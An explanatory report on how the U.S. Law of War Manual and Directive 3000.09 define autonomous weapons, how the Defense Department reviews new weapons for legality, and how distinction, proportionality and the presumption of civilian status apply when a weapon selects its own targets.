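# The U.S. Law of War Manual and the legal review of autonomous weapons

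## What the Manual is and how it defines the subject

The Department of Defense (DoD) Law of War Manual is the U.S. military's reference work on the law of war, the international rules on how states and armed groups may fight. These rules are also called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law. The department issued the Manual in June 2015 and last updated it in July 2023. Its roughly 1,200 pages cover topics including prisoners of war, occupation, naval warfare, neutrality and cyber operations. Section 6.5.9 devotes only a few pages to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own once activated.

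No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The U.S. position rests on general rules older than the technology, DoD lawyers' interpretation of those rules, and an internal policy, Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Public argument about "killer robots" often confuses whether the law permits a weapon with whether the department's own policy permits it.

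Since September 2025 the Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War. Executive Order 14347 made this a secondary designation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Manual and the directives use the older name.

### Authority and revisions

Before 2015 each service published its own books on the law of war. The Army published Field Manual 27-10 in 1956. Lawyers set out to update it in the late 1980s, and in the mid-1990s the project expanded into a manual for all the services. In *Framing Thoughts on the DoD Law of War Manual and this Commentary*, the opening chapter of a book-length critique, Newton writes that the whole effort took nearly three decades and that the resulting manual has 7,029 footnotes.

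The DoD Law of War Working Group, a body of department lawyers, prepares revisions to the Manual. Caroline Krass, the department's General Counsel at the time of the latest revision, described the process in the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). The group consulted lawyers at the combatant commands and at the Departments of State and Justice, and it considered comments from members of Congress, academics and civil society organizations. The Manual is intended for military commanders, legal practitioners and other DoD personnel, military and civilian.

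*Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the U.S. Department of Defense's press release for the 2023 edition, describes the Manual as "authoritative legal guidance for DoD personnel". In *Brief Overview of the Law of War for DoD Personnel*, Ney (2020) ties the Manual's authority within the department to Directive 2311.01, the policy that governs the DoD law of war program. A military lawyer advising a commander therefore works from the Manual's interpretation of the law rather than their own.

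The Manual has little authority outside the department. It is neither a statute enacted by Congress nor a treaty agreed to by other states. Krass wrote that it does not necessarily reflect the views of the U.S. government as a whole. *Read-Ahead Packet Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), a set of course readings that reprints most of the Manual's second chapter, carries a warning on its cover that the text does not reflect international consensus. The drafters also disclaim any "definitive explanation of all law of war issues". A foreign court could use the Manual as evidence of what the Pentagon believes the law to be, but not as evidence that Germany or Brazil agrees.

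The department has revised the text three times:

- The edition of May 31, 2016 rewrote the section on journalists, after what the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to the DoD Law of War Manual* (2016) describes as a dialogue with media organizations.
- The edition of December 13, 2016 expanded the discussion of proportionality, as the U.S. Department of Defense (2016) announced that day.
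- The edition of July 31, 2023 added a duty to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise, and a section on verifying targets. Voss (2023) counts these among significant changes in the department's interpretation of the law.

The department does not appear to have published a fourth revision by December 2026.

### The rules behind the Manual

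International law binds the United States through the treaties it has joined and through customary law, the rules that states follow in practice because they regard them as legally required. The Manual covers both. The United States has joined the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which it signed but never ratified. That 1977 treaty supplements the conventions and sets out the modern rules on targeting in detail.

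Most U.S. allies have ratified Additional Protocol I, but the United States has not, so their lawyers continue to use different legal methods. An allied lawyer can look up the precautions an attacker must take in Article 57 of the Protocol, which *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* also uses. A DoD lawyer has to find the equivalent duty in custom, and may conclude that the customary duty is somewhat less demanding than the treaty text or is worded differently. The two lawyers will usually agree on the outcome of a case, but may reach it for different reasons.

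Chapter II of the Manual starts from three principles: military necessity, humanity and honor. Necessity justifies the measures needed to defeat the enemy quickly and efficiently, as long as the law of war does not prohibit them. The Manual expressly rejects the old German doctrine that necessity can override the rules, a doctrine the war crimes tribunals also rejected after 1945. Humanity forbids whatever is not needed to defeat the enemy quickly and efficiently, and honor supports the system by giving each side some confidence in it. Where no specific rule applies, these principles are the general guide to conduct, though the Manual acknowledges that interpretations of a principle may vary more than interpretations of a rule. This matters a good deal for autonomous weapons, because they have no treaty of their own.

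The debate over autonomy is mostly about four more specific rules. *Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A gunner may shell an enemy artillery battery but not the village school down the road. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commander who expects a bomb aimed at one sniper to kill thirty families in the same building may not drop it, even though the sniper is a lawful target. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the commander expects beforehand, not on the actual outcome.

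*Feasible precautions* are the practicable steps an attacker must take to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. For example, a unit with a report that a warehouse holds weapons might check recent drone footage, then wait to attack until the night shift has gone home. Unlike the other three, the ban on *superfluous injury* protects enemy soldiers and concerns the design of the weapon. It rules out weapons that aggravate wounds without any matching military benefit, such as projectiles filled with glass.

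### Which weapons count as autonomous

Section 6.5.9 is in Chapter VI, on weapons, under the heading "Lawful Weapons" and just before the sections on superfluous injury and inherently indiscriminate weapons. This placement reflects the department's view that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful. The section borrows its working definition from Directive 3000.09. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, calls the January 2023 version the first major update since 2012.

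The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines three relevant terms in its glossary. An *autonomous weapon system* can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has activated it, with no further action from an operator. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon system is one that an operator can stop before it does unacceptable damage. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

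A weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator decides what to attack. The weapon itself may find and track potential targets, rank the ones an operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to impact. The operator's choice must be fairly specific. Under the directive, a "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank, so an operator who tells a weapon to destroy any tank of a given model within ten kilometers has left the selection to the weapon.

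A guided missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous, even if it is a "fire and forget" missile that nobody controls after launch. It can stay in that category even when its seeker locks on to the target only in flight, provided the crew's tactics and procedures maximize the chance that nothing except the chosen target lies within the seeker's view. This condition concerns how the crew uses the missile, not its hardware. On a plain reading of the definitions, the same missile becomes an autonomous weapon if a crew fires it into a stretch of sea to hit whatever warship it finds there.

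A ship's automatic defense against incoming missiles is autonomous, and it is operator-supervised because a sailor can halt it. The U.S. Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun, has worked this way since the 1980s because a crew may have only seconds to react. Kathleen Hicks, who signed the 2023 directive as Deputy Secretary of Defense, said the department has built autonomy into Phalanx and the Navy's Aegis destroyers for decades, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The directive exempts this kind of local defense from senior review, the extra approval by top officials that other autonomous weapons need, as long as the targets are materiel and not people.

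Loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive onto a target, can fall into any of the three categories. One that searches for its own target is autonomous, or operator-supervised if it has a link through which an operator can call off the attack. One that only follows and strikes a target the operator has picked out, such as a truck on a video feed, is semi-autonomous.

These definitions do not mention artificial intelligence, so a decades-old gun with simple software qualifies, while an AI system that only recommends targets to an operator does not. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) emphasizes this breadth and notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch define autonomous weapons in much the same way. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or mines, even though they fit or nearly fit its own description. Section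 6.5.9 of the Manual treats mines as a rudimentary kind of autonomous weapon.

The 2023 text also replaced "human operator" with "operator", a change that *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* singles out. The change probably matters less than it seems, because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published that July, that people apply the categories inconsistently and routinely conflate them. Tan also questions whether the categories are nuanced enough, but wants them updated rather than replaced. The examples above support the complaint about conflation, because a category that depends on how a crew uses a weapon on a given day is easy to misapply to the weapon itself. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, made a related complaint in March 2026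 in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Horowitz said nobody knows what people mean by "fully autonomous weapons", a phrase the AI company Anthropic had used in its dispute with the department. The directive does not have a category for fully autonomous weapons.

Outsiders can do little to check how the department categorizes its own weapons. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about specific systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

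The definitions may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a broader definition that would treat a whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, and so include targeting software that the current text leaves out. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could put U.S. and allied troops at risk. The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by December 2026, which leaves the January 2023 definitions as the public ones.

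### Law, policy and diplomatic position

A presidential memorandum can order a new Directive 3000.09 in three months, but it cannot order a new rule of distinction. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War*, a list its General Counsel keeps online, partly reflects this difference. It puts the directives under one heading and U.S. working papers on autonomous weapons under another. The United States submitted those papers to meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva.

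| Kind of statement | Where to find it | What force it has |
|---|---|---|
| Law as the United States reads it | The Manual, including section 6.5.9 | The treaties and customary rules bind U.S. forces. The Manual gives DoD's interpretation of them, which other states may dispute. |
| Internal policy | Directives 3000.09 (autonomy), 2311.01 (law of war program) and 5000.01 (acquisition) | Binds DoD personnel. The department's leaders can amend it, and can waive some of it. |
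| Diplomatic position | U.S. working papers to the CCW, 2017 to 2023 | Sets out what the United States argues or proposes to other governments. Creates no binding rule. |

The documents mix law and policy more than the table suggests. Newton finds in the Manual "an overlay of specific US policy imperatives", and section 6.5.9 itself describes Directive 3000.09 alongside the law. The directive also repeats legal duties. It requires people who use these weapons to follow the law of war, which they would have to do even without the directive. To tell whether a particular sentence states law or policy, it helps to ask whether the duty would remain if the department withdrew the document. The requirement for senior review would end, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can already waive it in cases of urgent military need. Proportionality would remain, because it is a legal duty that nobody in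 the department can waive.

Policy can also require more than the law does. *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict*, a chapter in a handbook for soldiers and Marines, cites the department's policy that its members comply with the law of war in every armed conflict, "however such conflicts are characterized", and in all other military operations. The law of war does not itself apply to every military operation, so a U.S. commander on a mission outside any armed conflict follows its rules because the department has ordered it.

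## How a new weapon is reviewed for legality

Before the Department of Defense buys a weapon, one of its lawyers must give an opinion on whether the purchase is lawful. During the First World War, the Army's Judge Advocate General's office advised that a new armor-piercing bullet was lawful, but pilots hesitated to use it because they feared what the Germans would do to them if they were captured. The department had no formal review procedure until 1974. Around that time, an Army general told Congress that lawyers did not see every new weapon and that he could not call such reviews frequent.

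The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) gave this history in its answers to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The answers quote the Manual's December 2016 text and describe the review in unusual detail.

### The three questions

Section 6.2.2 of the Manual gives the reviewing lawyer three questions:

1. Is the weapon's intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury?
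2. Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate?
3. Does it fall within a class of weapons that the law specifically prohibits?

If the answer to any of them is yes, the department may not acquire the weapon.

Section 6.1.1 describes a weapon as *illegal per se* if a treaty that binds the United States, or customary law, prohibits its use in all circumstances. The Manual's example is the blinding laser. A 1995 protocol to the CCW bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, whatever the target or tactic. Most weapons, such as rifles, are lawful in themselves, but a soldier can use them unlawfully, for instance by shooting a wounded enemy who can no longer fight.

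The history of these lasers also shows that the result of a review depends on the law at the time. In 1988 the Army's Judge Advocate General considered the use of lasers as antipersonnel weapons and, in the resulting memorandum, treated Sweden's failure to win support for a ban as an acknowledgment that their use was legal. Seven years later states agreed on the protocol. If the United States joined a treaty against some autonomous weapons, its reviews would change in the same way. The department told SIPRI that it would then review its existing weapons against the new obligation.

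Section 6.7.1 defines an *inherently indiscriminate* weapon as one whose use would necessarily violate distinction or proportionality. The Manual includes weapons designed to attack or terrorize civilians, and gives the example of the bombs Japan attached to free-floating, long-range balloons in the Second World War. It also includes weapons that necessarily cause excessive incidental harm, such as "blind" or essentially random weapons that nobody can direct at a military objective with any certainty.

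Even if a weapon passes all three questions, the law may still restrict its use. The lawyer compares any restrictions with the *concept of employment*, the plan for how troops will use the weapon. If the plan for a booby trap would let soldiers attach it to a religious object, which another CCW protocol forbids, the lawyer would advise on training or standard procedures to prevent that use. The lawyer may also recommend new doctrine or rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force.

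### Why autonomous weapons usually pass

An autonomous drone injures people in the same way as a piloted drone with the same ordinary explosive warhead, so its targeting software rarely affects whether it causes superfluous injury. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class. Under Section 6.2.1 of the manual, new technology does not make a weapon illegal, and a weapon can be legal even if states have not established a general practice of using it.

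The more serious test is whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate, but it rules out only weapons whose use would necessarily break the rules. A munition that often mistakes buses for armored vehicles could kill many civilians in a city, but it would pass because it could be used lawfully in an empty desert where the only vehicles are enemy tanks. An autonomous weapon would fail only if its designers meant it for attacks on civilians, or if its effects were so uncontrollable that no realistic use could comply with the law.

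This standard is easy to meet, and poor reliability alone will rarely cause a weapon to fail the review. The U.S. Department of Defense told SIPRI that technical performance as such is generally no basis for prohibiting a weapon. It described testing as prudent military practice but generally not a legal requirement, and argued that forces would be much more likely to avoid a poorly performing weapon for practical reasons than for legal ones. That argument is convincing for a rifle that jams, because the soldier notices at once, but less convincing for software that misidentifies a bus, because the unit that launched the weapon may never learn of the mistake.

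Targeting questions generally do not decide the review either, because whether an attack is directed at a military objective may depend on facts that nobody has until a particular operation. But according to the department's answers, a lawyer who receives a specific concept of employment should generally also check it against the targeting rules. A plan to search ten square kilometers of desert for thirty minutes gives the lawyer much more to check than a plan to "destroy enemy armor."

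### Who conducts the review, and its limits

Each military service reviews its own weapons, and the department has no single review body. In 2017 the Judge Advocates General of the Army, Navy and Air Force were responsible for these reviews, except that the Air Force's General Counsel handled its most secret programs. Lawyers in different services often share their opinions, but each service must obtain its own review even if another has already approved the same weapon.

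Department-wide policy generally does not specify when the review happens or what information the lawyer must receive. Under the 2017 rules, the Navy wanted a plain-language memorandum describing the weapon's parts, how it works, how sailors would use it, and how its accuracy compares with that of similar weapons. The Army required a general description of the weapon, including its mission and desired ballistic effects. For an autonomous weapon, that description could leave out the most important risk, that the software chooses the wrong target.

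The Department of Defense can use streamlined procedures to buy urgently needed weapons, but not to review their legality, which a lawyer must still do.

The reviewing lawyer also has limited power. A lawyer acting alone generally cannot attach conditions to a weapon's use, such as a rule that troops may fire it only at sea. When SIPRI asked whether the lawyer's decision was binding, the U.S. Department of Defense replied that buying a weapon inconsistent with international law would violate its own policy. The department generally does not publish the opinions, because they are confidential legal advice and may contain trade secrets or classified information. Outsiders therefore cannot check how lawyers have applied the three questions to a particular autonomous weapon.

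### The current rules

The department has since replaced several of the documents it cited to SIPRI. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes the newer versions. Colonel Andrew McKee, a senior Army lawyer in Europe, and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, who teaches at West Point, wrote it.

- Directive 2311.01, on the law of war program, requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. The version in force in 2017 referred readers to other documents for this requirement.
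- Directive 5000.01, on acquisition, requires weapons and information systems to comply with treaties, customary law and the law of war. An authorized attorney must conduct the review.
- Army Regulation 27-53 requires a review before the Army fields any weapon. The Army's National Security Law Division conducts most of these reviews for the Judge Advocate General.

In 2017, the department cited Navy and Air Force rules from 2011, and the Air Force was already revising its own.

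Recent changes to how the department buys drones and counter-drone weapons have kept the legal review but may put more pressure on it. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported that Secretary Hegseth had ordered a new portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on a later memo about counter-drone weapons, which Hegseth issued on November 5, 2026. In it, he told officials to send completed legal reviews to the General Counsel's office through the legal adviser of a counter-drone task force. He also told them to record any delay or denial of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction".

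Hegseth wrote in the memo that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. The United States holds that no treaty or customary rule requires it to conduct legal reviews, which would make them self-imposed restrictions too. Hegseth nevertheless assumed that the reviews would continue. The memo covers only counter-drone weapons, so it is limited evidence about acquisition as a whole.

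### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials as well as a legal review. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023) requires three officials to approve them before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first decision, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second.

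The directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only materiel;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
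- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of jamming.

Whether the first exemption applies can depend on how the weapon is intended to be used. Tan's example is the Altius, a drone made by Anduril that could plausibly count as autonomous. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack. The Altius would probably be exempt if it were used only in that way. If a commander wanted to let it choose its own targets, the directive would require specific approval first.

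| | Legal review | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | All weapons | Autonomous weapons outside the four exemptions |
| Who acts | An authorized attorney gives an opinion | Three senior officials approve or refuse |
| Timing | No general stage set by DoD policy | Before formal development and before fielding |
| Urgent cases | Still required | The Deputy Secretary can waive it |

Before development, the officials must verify that lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review in coordination with the department's General Counsel. Before fielding, they must verify that lawyers have completed a further legal review.

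The Deputy Secretary's waiver would also lift this check by the officials, but it does not appear to remove the legal review. A separate part of the directive requires a legal review, as do Directives 5000.01 and 2311.01, and the waiver clause does not mention any of these requirements.

### Whether international law requires a review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but the United States is not, so Article 36 would bind it only if the article also reflected customary law.

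The U.S. Department of Defense regards legal review of new weapons as a best practice and denies that customary international law requires it. Its main argument is that few states conduct such reviews. The department cited a 2006 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that named only nine states known to have a review process.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) presents the arguments for and against a duty to review weapons under customary international law. International courts have sometimes treated very wide participation in a treaty as evidence of custom, and the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868 also included a duty to review weapons. But fewer than 20 states are known to conduct reviews, which suggests that many parties to the Protocol ignore Article 36. Among states outside the Protocol, only the United States and Israel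 are known to review weapons, and neither accepts that custom requires it to. On this evidence, the U.S. position is stronger.

The ICRC also relies on a different rule, the duty in the Geneva Conventions to "respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war. Buchan agrees that a state cannot meet this duty without checking its weapons before it fields them. This obligation would be narrower than Article 36, which also applies while a state is studying or developing a weapon and covers every rule of international law that binds the state. McKee and Colclough likewise doubt that Article 36 is customary law but think states' wider duties imply a responsibility to assess new weapons. If that is right, the United States has a legal duty to carry out some review but may choose the procedure.

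Article 36 also differs from the U.S. test in requiring a reviewer to identify the circumstances in which a weapon would be unlawful, even if it is lawful in others. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather but badly at high speed on rough ground. The reviewer should give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle's use to conditions in which it can comply with the law. A U.S. lawyer could recommend the same limits but could not impose them alone.

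AI makes those limits harder to set. Developers cannot always explain why a system reaches its results, so good test scores may be "more luck than judgement", in Buchan's words. Systems may behave unpredictably in places unlike their training data, and some continue to learn after testing. An enemy can also deceive them, for example by altering a school bus so that software classifies it as a military transport. Buchan would require technical experts to show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to limit the system to defensive use, require direct human control or refuse approval. The U.S. procedure places no comparable legal burden on the developer, although the tests that Directive 3000.09 requires cover some of the same issues.

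### When soldiers retrain the software

In May 2025, a symposium of lawyers and technical experts discussed a difficult case in which an enemy puts tires on its tanks and autonomous weapons no longer recognize them as military targets. Engineers can retrain the software within hours. The participants considered whether the retrained weapon would need a new legal review before use.

Directive 2311.01 requires a review of modified weapons, but not every modification requires a new one. Under the Army's rules, as McKee and Colclough describe them, the original legal opinion lapses if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. Buchan proposes a similar "material change" test for Article 36 and rejects the view of Australia and some scholars that legal review of these weapons should continue throughout their service. Under Buchan's test, letting defensive cyber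 software attack an enemy's networks would require a new review, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not.

The retrained weapon is still meant to destroy tanks, so on a plain reading its intended use has not changed, but its effects may have. If the software has learned to associate tires with tanks, the weapon might now attack a farm truck carrying tires. Nobody can know without testing, so the lawyers may need test results before they can decide whether a new review is due.

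For the senior review, Directive 3000.09 requires new approval if a weapon's algorithms, targets, missions, operating environment or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Tires on a tank are a countermeasure, so if the first approval covered only undisguised tanks, the three officials might have to approve the weapon twice more, which they are unlikely to do within hours. Officials could avoid much of this delay by approving a defined range of retraining and tests in advance.

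McKee and Colclough argue that the Army's centralized legal reviews cannot keep pace with a war like the one in Ukraine, where each side quickly adapts to the other's innovations. They offer three proposals:

- Lawyers in field units would conduct preliminary reviews and send them up the legal chain for final approval as the weapon matures.
- Theater commanders and their legal staff would handle some categories of review. In one version, headquarters would review the basic system and the theater would review later modifications. The Army would also define more strictly what counts as a substantial modification.
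- The National Security Law Division would set up a streamlined board to prioritize urgent cases, with AI tools to help screen them.

Under the first proposal, as Buchan points out, a lawyer near the front may lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI system and have no expert to ask. Reviewing the basic system centrally and its modifications in the theater seems more promising, if the first review specifies which changes reviewers in the theater may approve and what tests those changes must pass. A faster board at headquarters would keep the expertise in one place but still depend on quick and reliable test results from the field.

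### Software that recommends targets

The other difficult case is software that can contribute to many deaths without directly injuring anyone. One example, which Buchan discusses, is Israel's Lavender system. It combines data to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets. Human analysts check its suggestions, and officers decide whom to attack.

That may put such software outside the U.S. review. The U.S. Department of Defense reported in 2017 that the services used different definitions of a weapon:

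- The Army covered devices with "an intended effect of injuring, destroying, or disabling" people or property. It limited weapon systems to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect.
- The Navy's definition was similar but also included components required for a weapon's operation.
- The Air Force covered devices designed to kill, injure, disable or temporarily incapacitate people, or to do the equivalent to property.

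A program that only recommends targets does not fit the Army or Air Force definition of a weapon well. The Navy's definition is broader, but it may not cover the program either, because a gun can fire without the recommendation. The Army definition comes from a 1979 regulation that the Army has since replaced.

Article 36 reaches further because it covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons. Buchan takes this to include equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, so software that recommends targets would need a review, but software that only maps terrain would not. The United States requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems, so a U.S. review of software depends on whether the software counts as part of one. Buchan suggests asking whether it is an integral part of the weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, count a targeting sensor installed in a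 missile as part of the missile. Under that approach, the same recognition program might be reviewed if it is installed in a missile but not if it runs on an analyst's computer.

Directive 3000.09 does not close the gap, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Directive 5000.01 may help, since it requires information systems as well as weapons to comply with the law of war. But this general duty does not ensure that a lawyer applies the three questions to the software, or that anyone tests how often it recommends a civilian as a target.

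## Who must obey distinction and proportionality when a weapon selects the target

Troops can use a weapon unlawfully even after it has passed legal review, so distinction and proportionality also apply to every attack. When a munition selects its own target, the attacking force might not know what that target is until the munition hits it. Section 6.5.9 of the Manual still places the legal duties on the people who use the weapon. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a working paper for the CCW meetings in Geneva, gives the same reasoning in more detail.

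### Why the duties fall on people

The argument has five steps:

1. No rule of the law of war specifically prohibits autonomy in weapons.
2. The rules on attacks bind persons, not objects.
3. A weapon therefore need not judge for itself whether its target is a military objective or whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.
4. The person using the weapon must make those judgments, and may not use it where they expect excessive harm.
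5. That person must also take feasible precautions, and may owe more of them as the weapon's autonomous functions become more sophisticated.

The ICRC (2025), a critic of the U.S. position, agrees that the law of war does not explicitly mention autonomous weapons, but holds that existing rules already strictly limit them and prohibit some types. The United States also accepts that general rules can prohibit a particular weapon, so the two sides differ mainly over how much those rules forbid.

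Distinction and proportionality clearly bind people, since a weapon cannot be tried in court, but it is harder to say which people. Under the 2017 paper, the obligations fall on states and other parties to a conflict, and individuals are expected to ensure compliance according to their roles. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) gives the example of a warning to civilians, where a commander may decide whether the warning is feasible and a different unit may deliver it. Several people can therefore share the duties for a single launch.

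The third step matters most. Armed forces have used homing missiles for many years, and the law has never required the missile to decide whether its target is lawful. A weapon is therefore not unlawful merely because its software cannot weigh civilian lives against military advantage. The argument in section 6.5.9 establishes that a person must make that judgment, but it does not establish that a person always can. They may be unable to judge well enough in advance, perhaps an hour before the strike and without seeing the target.

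As precautions, the 2017 paper suggests that an operator might monitor the weapon and stop it if it malfunctions or circumstances change. Designers might also add mechanisms that reduce the risk to civilians "while in no way decreasing the military advantages" of the weapon. Cases are harder when a safeguard reduces the weapon's military advantage. If a munition is limited to searching for ten minutes instead of an hour, fewer civilians may die but some tanks will escape. Whether a precaution is feasible depends on both humanitarian and military considerations, so the law might sometimes require the shorter search, but the paper gives little guidance on when.

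### An invented example

Suppose a munition uses recognition software to select targets, and the software classifies as military 90% of the military vehicles it assesses and, wrongly, 2% of the civilian ones. A commander can send a batch of these munitions to either of two areas. The software assesses each vehicle once, and there are enough munitions to attack every vehicle it classifies as military.

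| | Road near a town | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 10 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 190 | 10 |
| Expected attacks on military vehicles | 9 | 9 |
| Expected attacks on civilian vehicles | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of attacks that hit civilian vehicles | 30% | 2% |

The weapon could pass legal review, because troops could probably use it lawfully in the desert. But a commander who knew these figures might have to choose another weapon near the town.

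These figures are not enough to judge proportionality, which is not a comparison of vehicle numbers. The nine military vehicles might be missile launchers about to fire on a city, or trucks carrying spare uniforms. The 3.8 civilian vehicles might hold four drivers or more than a hundred bus passengers, and the table does not count anyone standing near the military vehicles. Averages can also mislead, because software that mistakes a popular local truck for an army one may attack every truck of that model. The 2% rate comes from tests, which may have used different vehicles in better weather.

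It is also unclear which rule covers the mistakes. Proportionality usually concerns civilians near a military target, but here the munition attacks the civilian vehicle itself, which looks more like a failure of distinction. According to the 2019 paper, a commander can respect distinction by intending to attack military objectives with a system reliable enough to direct force against them, and the remaining risk to civilians counts in the proportionality assessment. The United States did not specify how reliable the system must be.

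Proportionality also depends on what counts as one attack. The 2019 paper notes that a single firing may be only part of an attack. If the whole mission is one attack, the commander may weigh the expected harm to 3.8 civilian vehicles against the advantage of destroying nine military ones. If each strike were a separate attack, the strikes on civilian vehicles would bring no military advantage to justify the harm. The U.S. approach therefore works much better if the law treats the whole mission as one attack.

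### The duty to presume civilian status

In July 2023 the department changed what commanders must assume about a target. The 2016 text of section 5.4.3.2 stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the drafters of the 2015 edition rejected a presumption because they thought it might demand more certainty than war allows. They also feared that it would encourage defenders to ignore their duty to keep military objectives apart from civilians.

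Under the new text, commanders must presume that the law protects a person or object from attack unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. To overcome the presumption, they need an honest and genuine belief, reached through professional judgment, that the target is a military objective. The Manual sets no fixed standard of proof. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risks to civilians and friendly forces, and the military advantage, but speculation is never enough.

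The new section 5.5.3 requires feasible precautions to verify that a target is a military objective. Examples include observing it with surveillance platforms and reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals. When time is short, commanders may act "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of what they know.

Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, doubts that commanders now need more evidence than before. The old text made no presumption about a person's status, but a commander still needed information indicating that the person was a lawful target. The Army already presumed protection in practice. The United States had also ratified a CCW protocol on mines and booby traps in 1999 that contains a similar presumption for objects such as houses and schools. Since the Manual treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons,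 part of the presumption already applied to some autonomous weapons. Voss thinks presuming protection may affect commanders psychologically, but finds the "good faith" standard unclear.

Boothby welcomes the change but criticizes the drafting. Under Additional Protocol I, a target is presumed civilian when there is doubt about its status. The Manual's presumption seems to apply from the outset. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts argue that it requires soldiers to begin by treating everything around them as civilian.

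Voss's doubts are persuasive for human decisions, but the presumption may matter more for software. Designers must decide in advance what the software will do when it cannot classify an object, and under the presumption it should not attack.

Verification is harder when no person sees the target before the strike. Boothby's provisional view is that the duty of good faith then extends to those who buy, test, develop, install, activate and monitor the system, as well as those who command the operation. On that view, verification would begin long before launch. Engineers could test the software on the vehicles common in the area. Shortly before the attack, the unit could fly a drone over the road to count civilian traffic, then limit the weapon's search to a stretch where there was little.

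In the invented example, a vehicle that the software classifies as military is 98% likely to be military in the desert, but only 70% likely near the town. The 2019 paper discusses when an operator may rely on such an assessment. Reliance seems reasonable if false positives are very rare, other information supports the assessment and the situation is urgent, but unreasonable if errors are significant, the context contradicts the assessment and there is time to learn more. Near the town, a commander who is not under pressure should probably have an operator select each target, using the munition as a semi-autonomous weapon.

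### Whether autonomy can protect civilians

The United States also argues that autonomy can help armed forces obey these rules. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) describes five ways in which it could reduce harm to civilians:

- **Self-destruction:** anti-aircraft guns often fire rounds that destroy themselves in flight, so that those that miss do not fall on people below.
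- **Awareness of civilians:** AI can search hours of drone video, which may help commanders notice civilians they would otherwise have missed.
- **Prediction:** planning software can estimate the likely damage from a strike in minutes, where the work once took hours or days.
- **Accuracy:** the Sensor-Fuzed Weapon releases submunitions that detect and attack individual armored vehicles, instead of scattering unguided explosives over an area.
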